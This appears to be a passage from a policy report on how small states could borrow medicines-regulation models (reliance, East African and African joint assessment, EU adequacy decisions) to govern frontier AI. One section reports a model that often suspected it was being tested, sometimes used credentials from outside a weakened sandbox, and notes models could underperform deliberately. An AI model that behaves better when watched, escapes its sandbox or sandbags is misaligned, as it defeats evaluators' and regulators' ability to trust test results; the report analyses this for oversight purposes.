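The study does not explain Ghana's result. The products on the two routes may have differed, with simpler ones going to full review because no foreign authority had assessed them. Applications may also wait in a queue under either type of review. The identical means for generics and new substances suggest that some regulators supplied a single average for each route, and the 118 days for prequalified generics in Ghana come from only three products. These problems don't show that the Ghanaian figures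 are wrong, but the figures are weak evidence for anything beyond the conclusion that a shorter review does not guarantee a shorter wait.

Later evidence points the same way. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026), by AstraZeneca employees, describes a pilot in which the company asked 21 regulators to rely on EMA's review of a new use for one of its lung cancer drugs. Thirteen joined and received EMA's full report with only personal data removed. Nine of them approved the new use before the pilot closed in May 2025, taking 4.8 months on average instead of the usual 7.8. Kenya took about seven months instead of 12. But Nigeria took seven months instead of its usual three because audits at the agency held up every application, and Ghana had still not decided a year later because its move to a digital portal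 had left a backlog of paper applications. A foreign report shortens the scientific work but not delays with other causes.

Even where reliance is available, regulators often review everything themselves. *Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) examined applications for new medicines from 14 multinational companies in ten markets, including China, Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt, and found that regulators gave 59% of them a full assessment in 2021–22. Companies had supplied the WHO-style certificate with 63% of the fully assessed applications, and with 88% of those in Egypt. Officials apparently asked for the certificate out of habit or legal duty and did not use it to reduce their work.

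Colmagne Poulard and colleagues found that companies had used EMA as a reference for new approvals in 26 of 70 countries. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the survey counted a country only if at least five companies mentioned it. Neither study covers the makers of cheap generics that supply much of Africa.

### What depending on one reviewer costs

One strong reviewer can be more likely to catch a flaw than several weaker regulators working independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a product has a hidden flaw and seven small regulators each have a 10% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A single reviewer with a 60% chance is more likely to find it.

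| Who reviews | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Seven weak reviewers | 52% |
| One strong reviewer | 60% |
| One strong reviewer and seven weak ones | 81% |
| Two strong reviewers | 84% |
| Seven strong reviewers | 99.8% |

When all seven countries depend on one strong reviewer, there is a 40% chance that it misses the flaw and all seven approve the product. Reliance still lowers the average number of countries selling the flawed product from about six to just under three, because each weak regulator working alone would have approved it 90% of the time.

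Strong regulators lose a protection if they all defer to one among them. If seven of them review separately, just under three on average still approve the flawed product, the same as under reliance. But at least one of the seven will almost certainly have found the flaw and can warn the others, who can then withdraw the product. An agreement that let regulators in London, Tokyo and Singapore divide up the testing of AI models to save money would therefore give up some safety, while one that let regulators in Freetown and Vientiane rely on all three would not.

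The table also shows that modest local checks help. Adding the seven weak reviewers to the strong one raises the chance from 60% to 81%, provided that they share their findings. Adding a second strong reference instead raises it to 84% and takes less work. Both results assume that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If they all use the same faulty test, seven strong reviewers are no better than one, and this is a real danger with AI models.

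### Sources a relying state could use for AI

A ministry in a country without testers could already draw on several sources. Government institutes come closest to being a reference authority, because they answer to a government and not to the developer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) includes findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

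Developers publish their own safety reports. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Like the file a drug manufacturer submits, such a report contains most of the evidence, but a regulator would not accept it without an outside check.

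Outside evaluators now supply part of that check, and in autumn 2026 two developers gave them much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

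*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A two-month delay in publishing an assessment may be harmless for a medicine, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

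Unlike a bank examiner, who has a legal right of access, METR needs Anthropic's permission. A developer that disliked its evaluators could probably end such an arrangement, or never agree to one. A state relying on these evaluations would therefore get useful reports about the companies that welcome scrutiny and few about the others, which may be the ones it most needs to know about.

Reliance suits institutes' reports better than mutual recognition does, because the reports seldom contain a verdict that another country could recognise. A ministry relying on a report can use its findings to decide for itself whether a model may answer patients' questions or draft court documents.

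A ministry that runs an open model on its own servers could check in minutes that it has the version an institute tested, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of its model file with that of the tested file. It could not do this for a model that runs in the developer's data centre, where the company can change the safeguards without changing the model's name. The ministry would have to ask the company for a signed statement that the model is the same, as medicines regulators ask manufacturers. An abridged review could then cover local differences, such as whether the safeguards hold in Krio or Lao.

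### What AI evaluation still lacks

AI testers have no agreed standard. For medicines, Dangy-Caye and colleagues describe common technical guidelines as the basis for the trust between regulators that reliance requires. But WHO notes that different standards need not prevent reliance, especially where the relying authority has little capacity, so long as the reference authority's standards are at least as high. Sierra Leone could therefore rely on the British institute's tests without waiting for Britain and Japan to agree on a method. It would still not know whether the institute had tested for enough dangers. A maturity scale for AI institutes would help it judge this, but nobody has published one that governments accept.

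There is also no AI equivalent of the secure website through which WHO shares its reports. An official in Freetown who wants to know why an evaluator called a model's cyber skills worrying can read only what the developer lets the evaluator publish. Institutes could copy the medicines procedure almost step by step, with one consent form per country, named readers and a confidentiality undertaking. They would still want to withhold findings that could help an attacker, and to give foreign officials the conclusion, an outline of the methods and the name of someone they can question.

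The most serious gap is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. In the British institute's test, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend, in 96% of cases. Tenofovir works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a model that recognises a test could behave better during it.

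Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed test environment that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Training may have made the newer model better behaved, or it may have acted differently because it suspected a test. It voiced such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The figures don't show which explanation is correct.

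Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that solves a hard problem in virology has shown that it can, although a model could also deliberately underperform. A relying state should therefore give more weight to a report that a model can do something dangerous than to a report that it behaved well. If the model recognised every test, several favourable reports deserve little more weight than one, because the evaluators' mistakes are not independent.

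### Who answers for a borrowed judgement

Critics of reliance object that a reference authority answers to its own public. The FDA weighs benefits and risks for Americans, and members of Congress face no electoral pressure over side effects in Togo. The objection is stronger for AI. A national safety institute has good reason to look first at threats to its own country, so election deepfakes in Hausa are unlikely to be a high priority in London or Washington. An institute's government may also be reluctant to embarrass a domestic company that earns a great deal abroad.

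WHO replies that reliance is not outsourcing, because the relying regulator still makes its own decision. WHO also expects it to keep the expertise for work a foreign authority cannot do, such as monitoring side effects and checking products on sale. This is correct in law, but in practice a regulator's independence depends on whether it uses that freedom. In AstraZeneca's pilot, seven regulators, including those of Kenya and Nigeria, approved the drug's new use without asking any questions. Litsiou and colleagues take this as a sign that the regulators agreed with EMA, but they could also have asked nothing because they had not read the report closely.

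Local monitoring is also weaker than the reply implies. According to WHO, countries sent 3.2 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025 to the worldwide database it runs with a centre in Uppsala. About 82,000 of them, less than 3%, came from WHO's African Region, which has roughly a seventh of the world's people. A flaw that mainly affected Africans could go unnoticed for a long time.

The objection therefore justifies keeping more staff on monitoring, but it gives little reason for every country to review every product. Burundi's four reviewers could protect patients better by finding out what happens in the country's hospitals than by repeating EMA's work, and reliance gives them time to do so. It would likewise give four officials responsible for AI time to collect reports from banks, hospitals and schools about what models had done. WHO warns governments against using reliance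 as an excuse to cut their regulators' budgets, which finance ministers will be tempted to do.

A reference authority can also take on some responsibility to people abroad. EMA assesses certain medicines meant for use outside the EU, and experts from the countries concerned may observe and take part. An AI institute could do the same for a model that several West African governments want to use in clinics, if someone funded the assessment.

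Measured by the same tasks and differences as the earlier methods, reliance gives these results:

| Task or difference | Result for reliance |
|---|---|
| Know the models | Partly: only the models that a trusted tester has examined. |
| Judge the risks | Yes, as far as the tests are sound, and with very few staff. |
| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: it supplies reasons for a decision but no power over the developer. |
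| Share warnings | Partly: a reference authority can pass on later findings, as WHO does. |
| Host no evasion | No. |
| No customs post | Good for files that a ministry installs, no help with private copies. |
| Distant developers | Partly: their evaluators' reports are within reach, the companies are not. |
| Rapid new versions | Yes: a decision can take days once a report exists. |
| Harm without approval | No. |

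Reliance is the cheapest of the methods discussed so far and the only one a single government could start next month. It also leaves that government dependent on funding decisions made elsewhere. WHO's prequalification and regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after donors cut their funding, and the 69 regulators that had joined its procedure for medicines and vaccines could not prevent it. A new government in London or Washington could shrink a safety institute just as quickly, so a state that relies on others' AI evaluations should name at least two sources, preferably under different governments.

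## Joint assessment and shared agencies

In a joint assessment, a regulator helps write the questions that reviewers ask, which it cannot do when it relies on a foreign report. A small authority can therefore raise local concerns, and its reviewers learn from more experienced colleagues. Some regions have also set up a permanent agency to organise this work, and African medicines regulators have tried both approaches.

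### How East African regulators review a medicine together

Four authorities in the EAC each lead one function. Tanzania's leads the assessment of medicines, Uganda's the factory inspections, Rwanda's the information systems and Kenya's the quality management. The first joint reviews took place in 2015. Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community Joint Assessment Procedure*, describe nine steps, with deadlines counted from the day the company applies:

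1. *Submission.* The company sends its file to Tanzania's regulator.
2. *Screening.* By day 10, Tanzania checks that the file is complete and whether the factory has passed an inspection.
3. *Planning.* By day 45, Tanzania schedules the review. If the factory needs a visit, Uganda leads it, which can take another 180 days.
4. *First review.* Two national regulators finish their assessment by day 65.
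5. *Joint session.* By day 90, representatives of all seven authorities discuss the findings and send the company a single list of questions. They can do this up to three times.
6. *Recommendation.* By day 270, the regulators send their recommendation to the EAC Secretariat.
7. *Notification.* By day 300, the Secretariat tells the company the result.
8. *National applications.* By day 360, the company applies to each country where it wants to sell and pays each one's fee.
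9. *National approval.* Each regulator decides within 90 working days.

Each round of questions may last about 180 days, so the timetable has room for only one between the joint session and the recommendation. The final stage has more slack, and even if everyone meets every deadline, a medicine's first national approval can come up to 16 months after the company applies.

The stronger authorities do most of the work. Of the 62 reviewers who took part, 19 came from mainland Tanzania and 20 from Uganda. The stronger authorities take the new and complicated files, while the weaker ones process companies' answers to questions. One regulator complained about the unequal load, although dividing it equally would have slowed the reviews.

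### What the joint reviews achieved

The first test came in 2015, when the drug company Roche applied for joint assessment of two cancer medicines, bevacizumab and trastuzumab. The FDA had approved them in 2004 and 1998, but no EAC country had registered either. Mainland Tanzania registered both within four months of the application, and Kenya and Uganda followed. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) compares this with an average of two years before the scheme began.

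By August 2019, the regulators had held ten joint sessions, considered 83 applications and recommended 36 of them. Some of the other 47 were presumably still under review. The median time from application to decision was 372 days, and companies used 170 of those days to answer questions. In 2019 the median was 240 days.

Later figures make the improvement look less steady. *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023) covers medicines that received a recommendation between 2018 and 2021. The median time was 933 days in 2018, 311 in 2019, 274 in 2020 and 606 in 2021. The study groups medicines by year of decision, so a year in which regulators cleared old files looks slow. Eleven of the 19 medicines approved in 2018 had entered the system in the first five months of 2016. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in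 Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. The process has probably become faster, but comparing only 2015 with 2023 leaves out the high medians of 2018 and 2021.

Some of the delay was administrative. In 2020 the Secretariat took a median of 140 days to tell companies the result, against a target of 30, because official letters had to pass through several layers of approval. The joint reviewers took a median of 57 days that year to review biological medicines, which strong regulators elsewhere had already approved.

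Joint review has remained a small part of the regulators' work. After about ten years, the scheme had reviewed some 202 products and recommended 107, according to a 2024 survey by Ngum and colleagues. The seven authorities received about 3,450 national applications in 2022, while companies submitted 44 applications for joint review in 2023. With so few joint applications, the scheme could not have cleared the authorities' backlogs even if it had worked perfectly.

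Joint assessment may matter more for its effect on the regulators themselves. Some authorities employed no assessors before joint reviews began. Staff from different countries read the same files, visited one another's offices and wrote reports together, and all seven authorities named training as a benefit. Rwanda, Zanzibar and South Sudan now have separate regulators, whereas Rwanda and Zanzibar previously had only departments or boards inside their health ministries. Their governments and WHO also worked towards this, so the joint scheme was only partly responsible.

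Regulators also told Ngum and colleagues that companies sometimes avoided the joint process by applying to a less strict country. A generic medicine normally needs proof of bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. Joint reviewers always required this proof, but some national authorities had waived it for certain products. A strict voluntary review will always have this problem while companies can apply to a less strict authority nearby.

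### Where the process breaks down

After a joint recommendation, a company still needs a certificate from each country before it can sell the medicine there, and much of the time saved by the joint assessment is lost at this stage.

Miletic, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, surveyed companies in June and July 2022. Of those who answered, 83% said that Tanzania approved medicines within the 90-day limit after a joint recommendation. None said that Kenya did, and 83% said that Uganda did not. Many companies concluded that applying to each country separately was faster. Only 12 companies responded across all the questionnaires, and the percentages for the question about the 90-day limit are consistent with just six answering it. Miletic, Adam and colleagues work for drug companies and their international association.

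The regulators' own records are worse. Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues calculated the median time from recommendation to national certificate:

| Country | Median days to national approval, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | 515 |
| Uganda | 582 |
| Rwanda | 649 |
| Kenya | 683 |
| Burundi | 965 |

The target was 116 days. Tanzania does badly on the regulators' figures and well in the survey, probably because the two measure different things. The regulators count from when the Secretariat announces the recommendation, so their figures include any months before the company applies and pays, and industry therefore causes part of the delay it complains about. Companies answering a survey are more likely to remember how long the regulator kept them waiting.

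The rest comes from national procedure. Several authorities have their own scientific committee review a jointly assessed medicine again before they issue a certificate, and they often lack the evidence to do anything quicker. One regulator told Ngum and colleagues, "Only the list of products approved are shared without the report." That agency's reviewers had helped write an assessment that their own office could not then obtain. Some authorities did not count joint reviews as work that staff should do during office hours.

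Companies also apply only where they expect to make money, and a joint review lowers the cost of entering a small market without making the market larger. By 2019 only one medicine, the cancer drug cetuximab, had obtained approval from five authorities after a joint review, and none had obtained more. Burundi had approved two jointly reviewed medicines.

### The West and southern African versions

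ECOWAS and the southern African scheme ZAZIBONA also assess medicines jointly, but under different arrangements. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* describes the schemes' rules, and none of the three has a legal framework that obliges members to follow the result of a joint assessment.

| | EAC | ECOWAS | ZAZIBONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Always Tanzania | One regulator, changing every two years | Zimbabwe coordinates and assigns two regulators to each file |
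| When the company applies to each country | After the joint review | Up to two years after the joint review | Before the joint review, to at least two countries |
| Target for the recommendation | 315 days | 226 days | 270 days |
| Companies that got it on time, in the industry survey | 43% | 33% | None |

ECOWAS started its joint reviews in 2019 and had completed only seven by June 2022, according to *Assessment of the effectiveness and efficiency of the West Africa medicines regulatory harmonization initiative* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2022). Seven of the 15 regulators then in the bloc took part, and Ghana and Nigeria supplied ten of the 28 assessors. Applications were falling. Companies can also wait two years before applying nationally, which undoes much of the benefit of a quick regional review.

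ZAZIBONA removes that gap because the national regulators already hold the application when the joint review ends. Niyibizi and colleagues report that 152 of 235 jointly assessed products went on to national registration, and that each joint recommendation cost $2,768. The scheme grants active membership only to countries that can assess medicines and inspect factories. This protects the quality of the reviews, but it gives the countries with the least capacity the smallest role in them.

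### A continental review: the pilot of 2023 to 2025

The AU's medicines harmonization programme tried a single review for the whole continent. In November 2023 it asked manufacturers to propose priority medicines, and 18 submitted 64 proposals. The organisers shortlisted 24 products. AU governments appointed 78 assessors and 72 inspectors, who visited or examined factories in countries including India, Egypt and the United States.

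By the end of October 2025, the reviewers had listed 12 products, rejected two and deferred seven. They had removed three during the first round because the companies had not kept to the pilot's terms. EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* instead describes the seven deferred products as withdrawn. The difference matters to the manufacturers because a deferred application can continue in the next phase, while a withdrawn one has to start again.

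The 12 successful products took between 194 and 208 days to reach the list, within the target of 210. The scientific work took 148 to 162 days of that. Screening was much quicker than planned, sometimes taking one or two days instead of 15, but finished assessments then waited weeks for the next committee meeting. Translation from French into English delayed a few others. These figures come from Ismail and colleagues, who include a member of the programme that ran the pilot and the head of the agency that took it over. The pilot used selected products and a great deal of expert attention, so routine reviews may well be slower.

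National regulators responded to the continental result in different ways. In the cases that went well, Côte d'Ivoire reportedly approved one product within two working days, Tanzania within ten, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. Other regulators went back to a full national review because they did not know how to handle samples, labels or later changes to the product. Some had registered products before the continental review finished, which made the review pointless for them.

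### The African Medicines Agency

The pilot was a rehearsal for the African Medicines Agency, which opened in Kigali in October 2025. The AU's Executive Council had backed the idea in 2015. Heads of state adopted the treaty in February 2019, and it took effect in November 2021 after 15 ratifications. The agency has four organs:

- The Conference of State Parties, made up of health ministers from the countries that have ratified, sets policy and members' contributions. It meets at least once every two years.
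- The Governing Board oversees the agency. Five of its members are heads of national regulators, one from each of the AU's regions.
- The Secretariat, under Director General Delese Mimi Darko, runs the daily work.
- Technical committees assess products, inspect factories and give scientific opinions.

In October 2026 the agency inaugurated its first seven committees. According to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026), they cover the evaluation of medicines and vaccines, clinical trials, market control, testing laboratories, safety monitoring, inspections, and medical devices and diagnostics. Most of the experts come from national regulators. The agency plans to leave ordinary antibiotics and painkillers to those regulators and focus on vaccines, complex products and medicines of special importance to public health. In Adepoju's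 *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (2026), Darko says the agency adds nothing for a product such as paracetamol, which most regulators can already assess.

The agency planned to spend $7.57 million on a core team of 43 in its first eight months of operation, or about $176,000 a person, including recruitment and training. The total is much more than Zanzibar's regulator spends on 150 people in a year. The agency plans to add another 150 staff by 2030, but it has not published a detailed breakdown of its current budget. EMA is supporting it with a €10 million grant that runs until January 2029.

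By late October 2026, 34 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026), a newspaper editorial republished by allAfrica. Only three had joined since the previous December. South Africa, which has one of the continent's strongest regulators, had still not joined in July. Darko blames long parliamentary procedures more than opposition, although Ismail and colleagues also found that some regulators worried about losing authority.

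Even with ratification, the agency's opinions would not be binding, and each country would still decide whether to approve a product. The treaty's drafters chose this deliberately, and it probably won them more signatures. But it gives the agency the same weakness as the East African scheme, in which the shared work ends just before the national decision, the slowest step.

### The European route: one decision for 27 states

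The European Union closes this gap by law. A company sends one application to EMA, whose committee for human medicines has members from every EU state. Two of them lead the assessment with teams from their national regulators. The committee must give an opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then turns that opinion into an authorisation valid in every member state. Companies must use this route for some groups of medicines, including new ones for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

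National regulators still do the scientific work, much as they do in East Africa, and Malta gets an approval based on expertise it could not afford alone. A binding decision removes the need for repeated approvals, but a company can still choose not to launch its medicine in a small country, and each health system still decides whether to pay for it.

The African regulators could copy this only if their blocs had legal powers like the EU's, or at least if national laws gave an outside opinion automatic effect. An agreement on frontier AI would start with neither, so in its early years it would resemble the African agency much more than the European one.

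### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Governments with AI safety institutes already test models together. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is more accurate, since the members compare testing methods and do not approve models.

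American, British and Singaporean testers began by running similar tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. In 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the automatic graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their scores. Another exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber abilities.

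The language exercise suggests a better way to divide the work than the East African one, because smaller members can lead the tests in their own languages. Kenya is a member even though Segun and colleagues found no safety institute in Africa at the time of their study, so a country does not need one to take part.

Access is a more serious limit. The Llama and language exercises used open-weight models, so the testers did not need to ask the developers for access. For a closed model, the members would depend on the developer's consent or the EU's legal powers.

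### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asian leaders agreed at their summit in October 2025 to establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network, with its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. They did so by declaration, in keeping with the bloc's reliance on voluntary AI guides. The declaration gives the secretariat no power to require developers to hand over models or member states to act on test results.

Singapore has the region's most experienced testers, so it would be the natural choice to lead this network, as Tanzania does in the EAC. It would bring expertise that Laos and Cambodia lack, and its membership of the worldwide network would let it pass on new methods. But depending on one leader causes delays. In 2021 the initial screening of biological medicines in the East African scheme took 162 days, because Tanzania's regulator was short of reviewers and had other priorities. Singapore's testers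 also answer to their own government, which will sometimes want them for other work.

The East African record suggests some inexpensive rules for the Kuala Lumpur secretariat and its members. The secretariat could send the full report of every joint test to all members on the day the testers finish, and each member could name an official who must decide within a month how to respond. Governments could also agree to count joint testing as part of their officials' jobs. None of these rules requires a treaty, and each addresses a delay that the EAC's own regulators identified.

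### Proposals for an agency like the IAEA

Some people want a much stronger institution. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI projects would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The IAEA verifies what states declare rather than approving products. States declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and inspectors check this with measurements, seals and cameras. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. This method needs something that inspectors can count. Advanced chips and large data centres fit fairly well, but models do not. Such an agency could therefore help countries keep evasive developers out, but do little to tell them whether a given model is dangerous.

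A rule like the small quantities protocol in IAEA safeguards would suit states without AI developers. The protocol exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine reporting and inspection, and about a hundred states have one. Under a similar rule for AI, a country such as Burundi might only have to report large imports of chips.

The IAEA's treatment of powerful states is a much worse precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. If an AI agency copied these rules, its inspectors would have full access in countries that build no frontier models but would enter American and Chinese laboratories only by invitation. Small states need the opposite, since their safety depends mainly on what happens in those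 laboratories.

Creating an agency also takes time. The African Medicines Agency opened ten years after the AU's council endorsed it, even though it took no power away from national governments and built on six years of earlier cooperation. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, but a plan that depends on a new agency needs an interim arrangement until the agency opens.

### How much changes during a review

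AI capabilities can advance considerably during reviews this long. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Since 3.6 months is about 109.6 days, a review lasting *d* days spans growth of 2^(*d*/109.6). For the fastest product in the continental pilot, at 194 days, this gives 2^1.77, or about 3.4. The times from the medicines schemes give these results:

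| Review | Days | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Continental pilot, fastest product | 194 | 3.4 times |
| Continental pilot, slowest product | 208 | 3.7 times |
| EAC joint review, median in 2019 | 240 | 4.6 times |
| EAC joint review, median to 2019 | 372 | 10.5 times |
| Kenya's approval after a joint recommendation, median | 683 | 75 times |

The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend held, the best models would reach 92 to 101 hours by the end of a pilot-length review. Reviewers would have to finish in about 35 days to keep growth during the review below 25%.

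The calculation has limits. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. The trend may also slow down or speed up. A report on a model stays accurate for that version unless someone adds better tools or trains it further. The review goes out of date mainly because people start using other models.

Some tasks can therefore bear a delay of six or seven months:

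- Agreeing on test methods and training testers.
- Checking that an institute is competent.
- Testing safeguards in local languages, if each new model then goes through the same test.
- Assessing an open model that a ministry intends to run unchanged on its own computers for years.
- Registering large data centres, which take longer than that to build.

A joint review at this speed is too slow for deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release, and even less suitable for incident warnings, which have to arrive within days or hours. A government could quickly set conditions on a model's use in hospitals or courts based on one institute's report, and let a joint review confirm or change them later.

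Joint reviewers of AI models could also work faster than medicines regulators do. In the East African scheme, companies' answers took up almost half of the median review time, and the continental pilot lost weeks between committee meetings. Agreeing on test methods is slow, but AI testers could do it in advance and then apply the methods to each new model without reopening the discussion. A small standing committee could approve results between full meetings. AI reviews would routinely need the kind of special route that Africa's regulators use for emergencies. Nation's *Kenya joins continental push to end drug approval delays in Africa* describes such a route for mpox tests, through which three kits out of 11 applications won emergency approval in July 2025.

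Against the tasks and differences used for the earlier methods, joint assessment and a shared agency compare as follows:

| Task or difference | Joint assessment | Shared agency |
|---|---|---|
| Know the models | Partly: members see detailed results for the few models tested. | Yes, if developers must register with it. |
| Judge the risks | Yes, and local officials learn how to do it. | Yes, if it can hire good testers. |
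| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: each state must still act, and many act late. | Only if its decisions bind, as in the EU. |
| Share warnings | Partly: testers know whom to call, but may talk only at meetings. | Yes: permanent staff can receive and send them. |
| Host no evasion | No. | Yes, if it can inspect data centres. |
| No customs post | No help with websites or private copies. | Little, except for chips. |
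| Distant developers | Only with their consent, or for open models. | Only if the United States and China accept it. |
| Rapid new versions | Poor at the speed of medicines, better with methods agreed in advance. | Poor, unless a small committee can act between meetings. |
| Harm without approval | No. | Only if it has powers where the developers work. |

A state with four officials cannot send one to every joint test, and the worldwide network could not work with a hundred members of that size. The EU gets around this by sitting in the network as one member for 27 countries. ASEAN's secretariat, the AU or the EAC could ask for a similar seat and staff it with two or three people, who would attend the tests and send the full reports to member governments while the model was still in use.

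## Equivalence decisions and contract clauses in data protection

No international regulator oversees personal data that cross borders, so the European Union regulates the company that sends them. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if the data will keep comparable protection abroad. Either the European Commission has found that the destination country protects data well enough, or the sender must provide the protection itself, usually through a contract whose terms the Commission has written.

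### How the EU judges another country's law

EU law calls its equivalence decision an adequacy decision. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, in effect rather than in wording. Article 45 of the GDPR tells the Commission to weigh:

- the country's laws and respect for human rights, including the state's access to personal data and the remedies open to individuals;
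- whether the country has an independent data protection authority that works effectively;
- the international commitments the country has made.

The Commission publishes a draft, and the European Data Protection Board, made up of Europe's national data protection authorities, gives a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission then adopts the decision. For Brazil, the Commission asked for the Board's opinion on 5 September 2025, received it two months later and adopted its decision on 26 January 2026. These formal stages took less than five months, but they began only after the Commission had studied Brazilian law and written a draft.

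Companies can then send data to that country as if it were a member state, without a special contract or a risk assessment. A decision may also cover only part of a country. Canada's applies to commercial organisations under its private-sector privacy law, and the American one to companies that have joined a scheme called the Data Privacy Framework. In September 2026 the list contained 16 countries and territories, along with the European Patent Organisation:

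| Region | Countries and territories with an adequacy decision | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Andorra, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Jersey, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 7 |
| Americas | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, United States, Uruguay | 5 |
| Asia and the Pacific | Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 4 |
| ASEAN | None | 0 |
| Africa | None | 0 |

Small countries can receive equivalence decisions. Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Jersey have them, and each has around 100,000 people or fewer, but all five are rich and have close ties to Europe.

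Kenya may become the first African state on the list. On 16 November 2026 the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's data commissioner announced progress towards a mutual arrangement, under which each side would accept the other's data protection (McGrath and Kassait, 2026, *Joint press statement*). Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that both welcomed the end of negotiations, which Musoba (2026), in *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*, describes as technical. The arrangement has not yet taken effect.

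### Review, and the two Schrems judgments

The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend, amend or repeal it. In January 2024 it reported on eleven decisions that predated the GDPR and kept them all. The European Data Protection Board also comments on reviews. Its *Statement 2/2026* (2026) covers the first review of South Korea's decision, which dates from December 2021. But the Commission is reviewing its own decisions, and it has trade relations to protect.

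The Court of Justice has been a stricter check on these decisions. In July 2000 the Commission accepted an American scheme called Safe Harbor. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States, and in October 2015 the court annulled the Commission's decision. The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from July 2016 until July 2020, when the court annulled it in a second case involving Schrems. The judges found that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans had too little redress.

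President Biden responded in October 2022 with an order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission then accepted the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Companies had been without an adequacy decision for the United States for nine months after the first judgment and almost three years after the second. Safe Harbor's 15-year life was also a problem, because Europeans' data crossed the Atlantic under a decision that the court eventually found invalid.

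The third decision is also in dispute. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court refused in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, and Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court created a separate problem in *Trump v. Slaughter* by upholding the president's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by Schrems's own campaign group, noyb, argues that the Commission's decision must now be withdrawn, because EU treaty law requires independent oversight and it relies on the FTC 259 times. Schrems is preparing another case.

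The European Data Protection Board also asked for a review, noting that the Commission's decision refers to limits on the president's power to remove FTC members. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials see no threat to the framework. The American official said that the FTC could still enforce the companies' promises, and his European counterpart said that the Commission was still assessing the ruling. Their confidence seems premature, because independence is one of the criteria in Article 45, and an agency can keep all its legal powers but hesitate to use them against a company the president favours.

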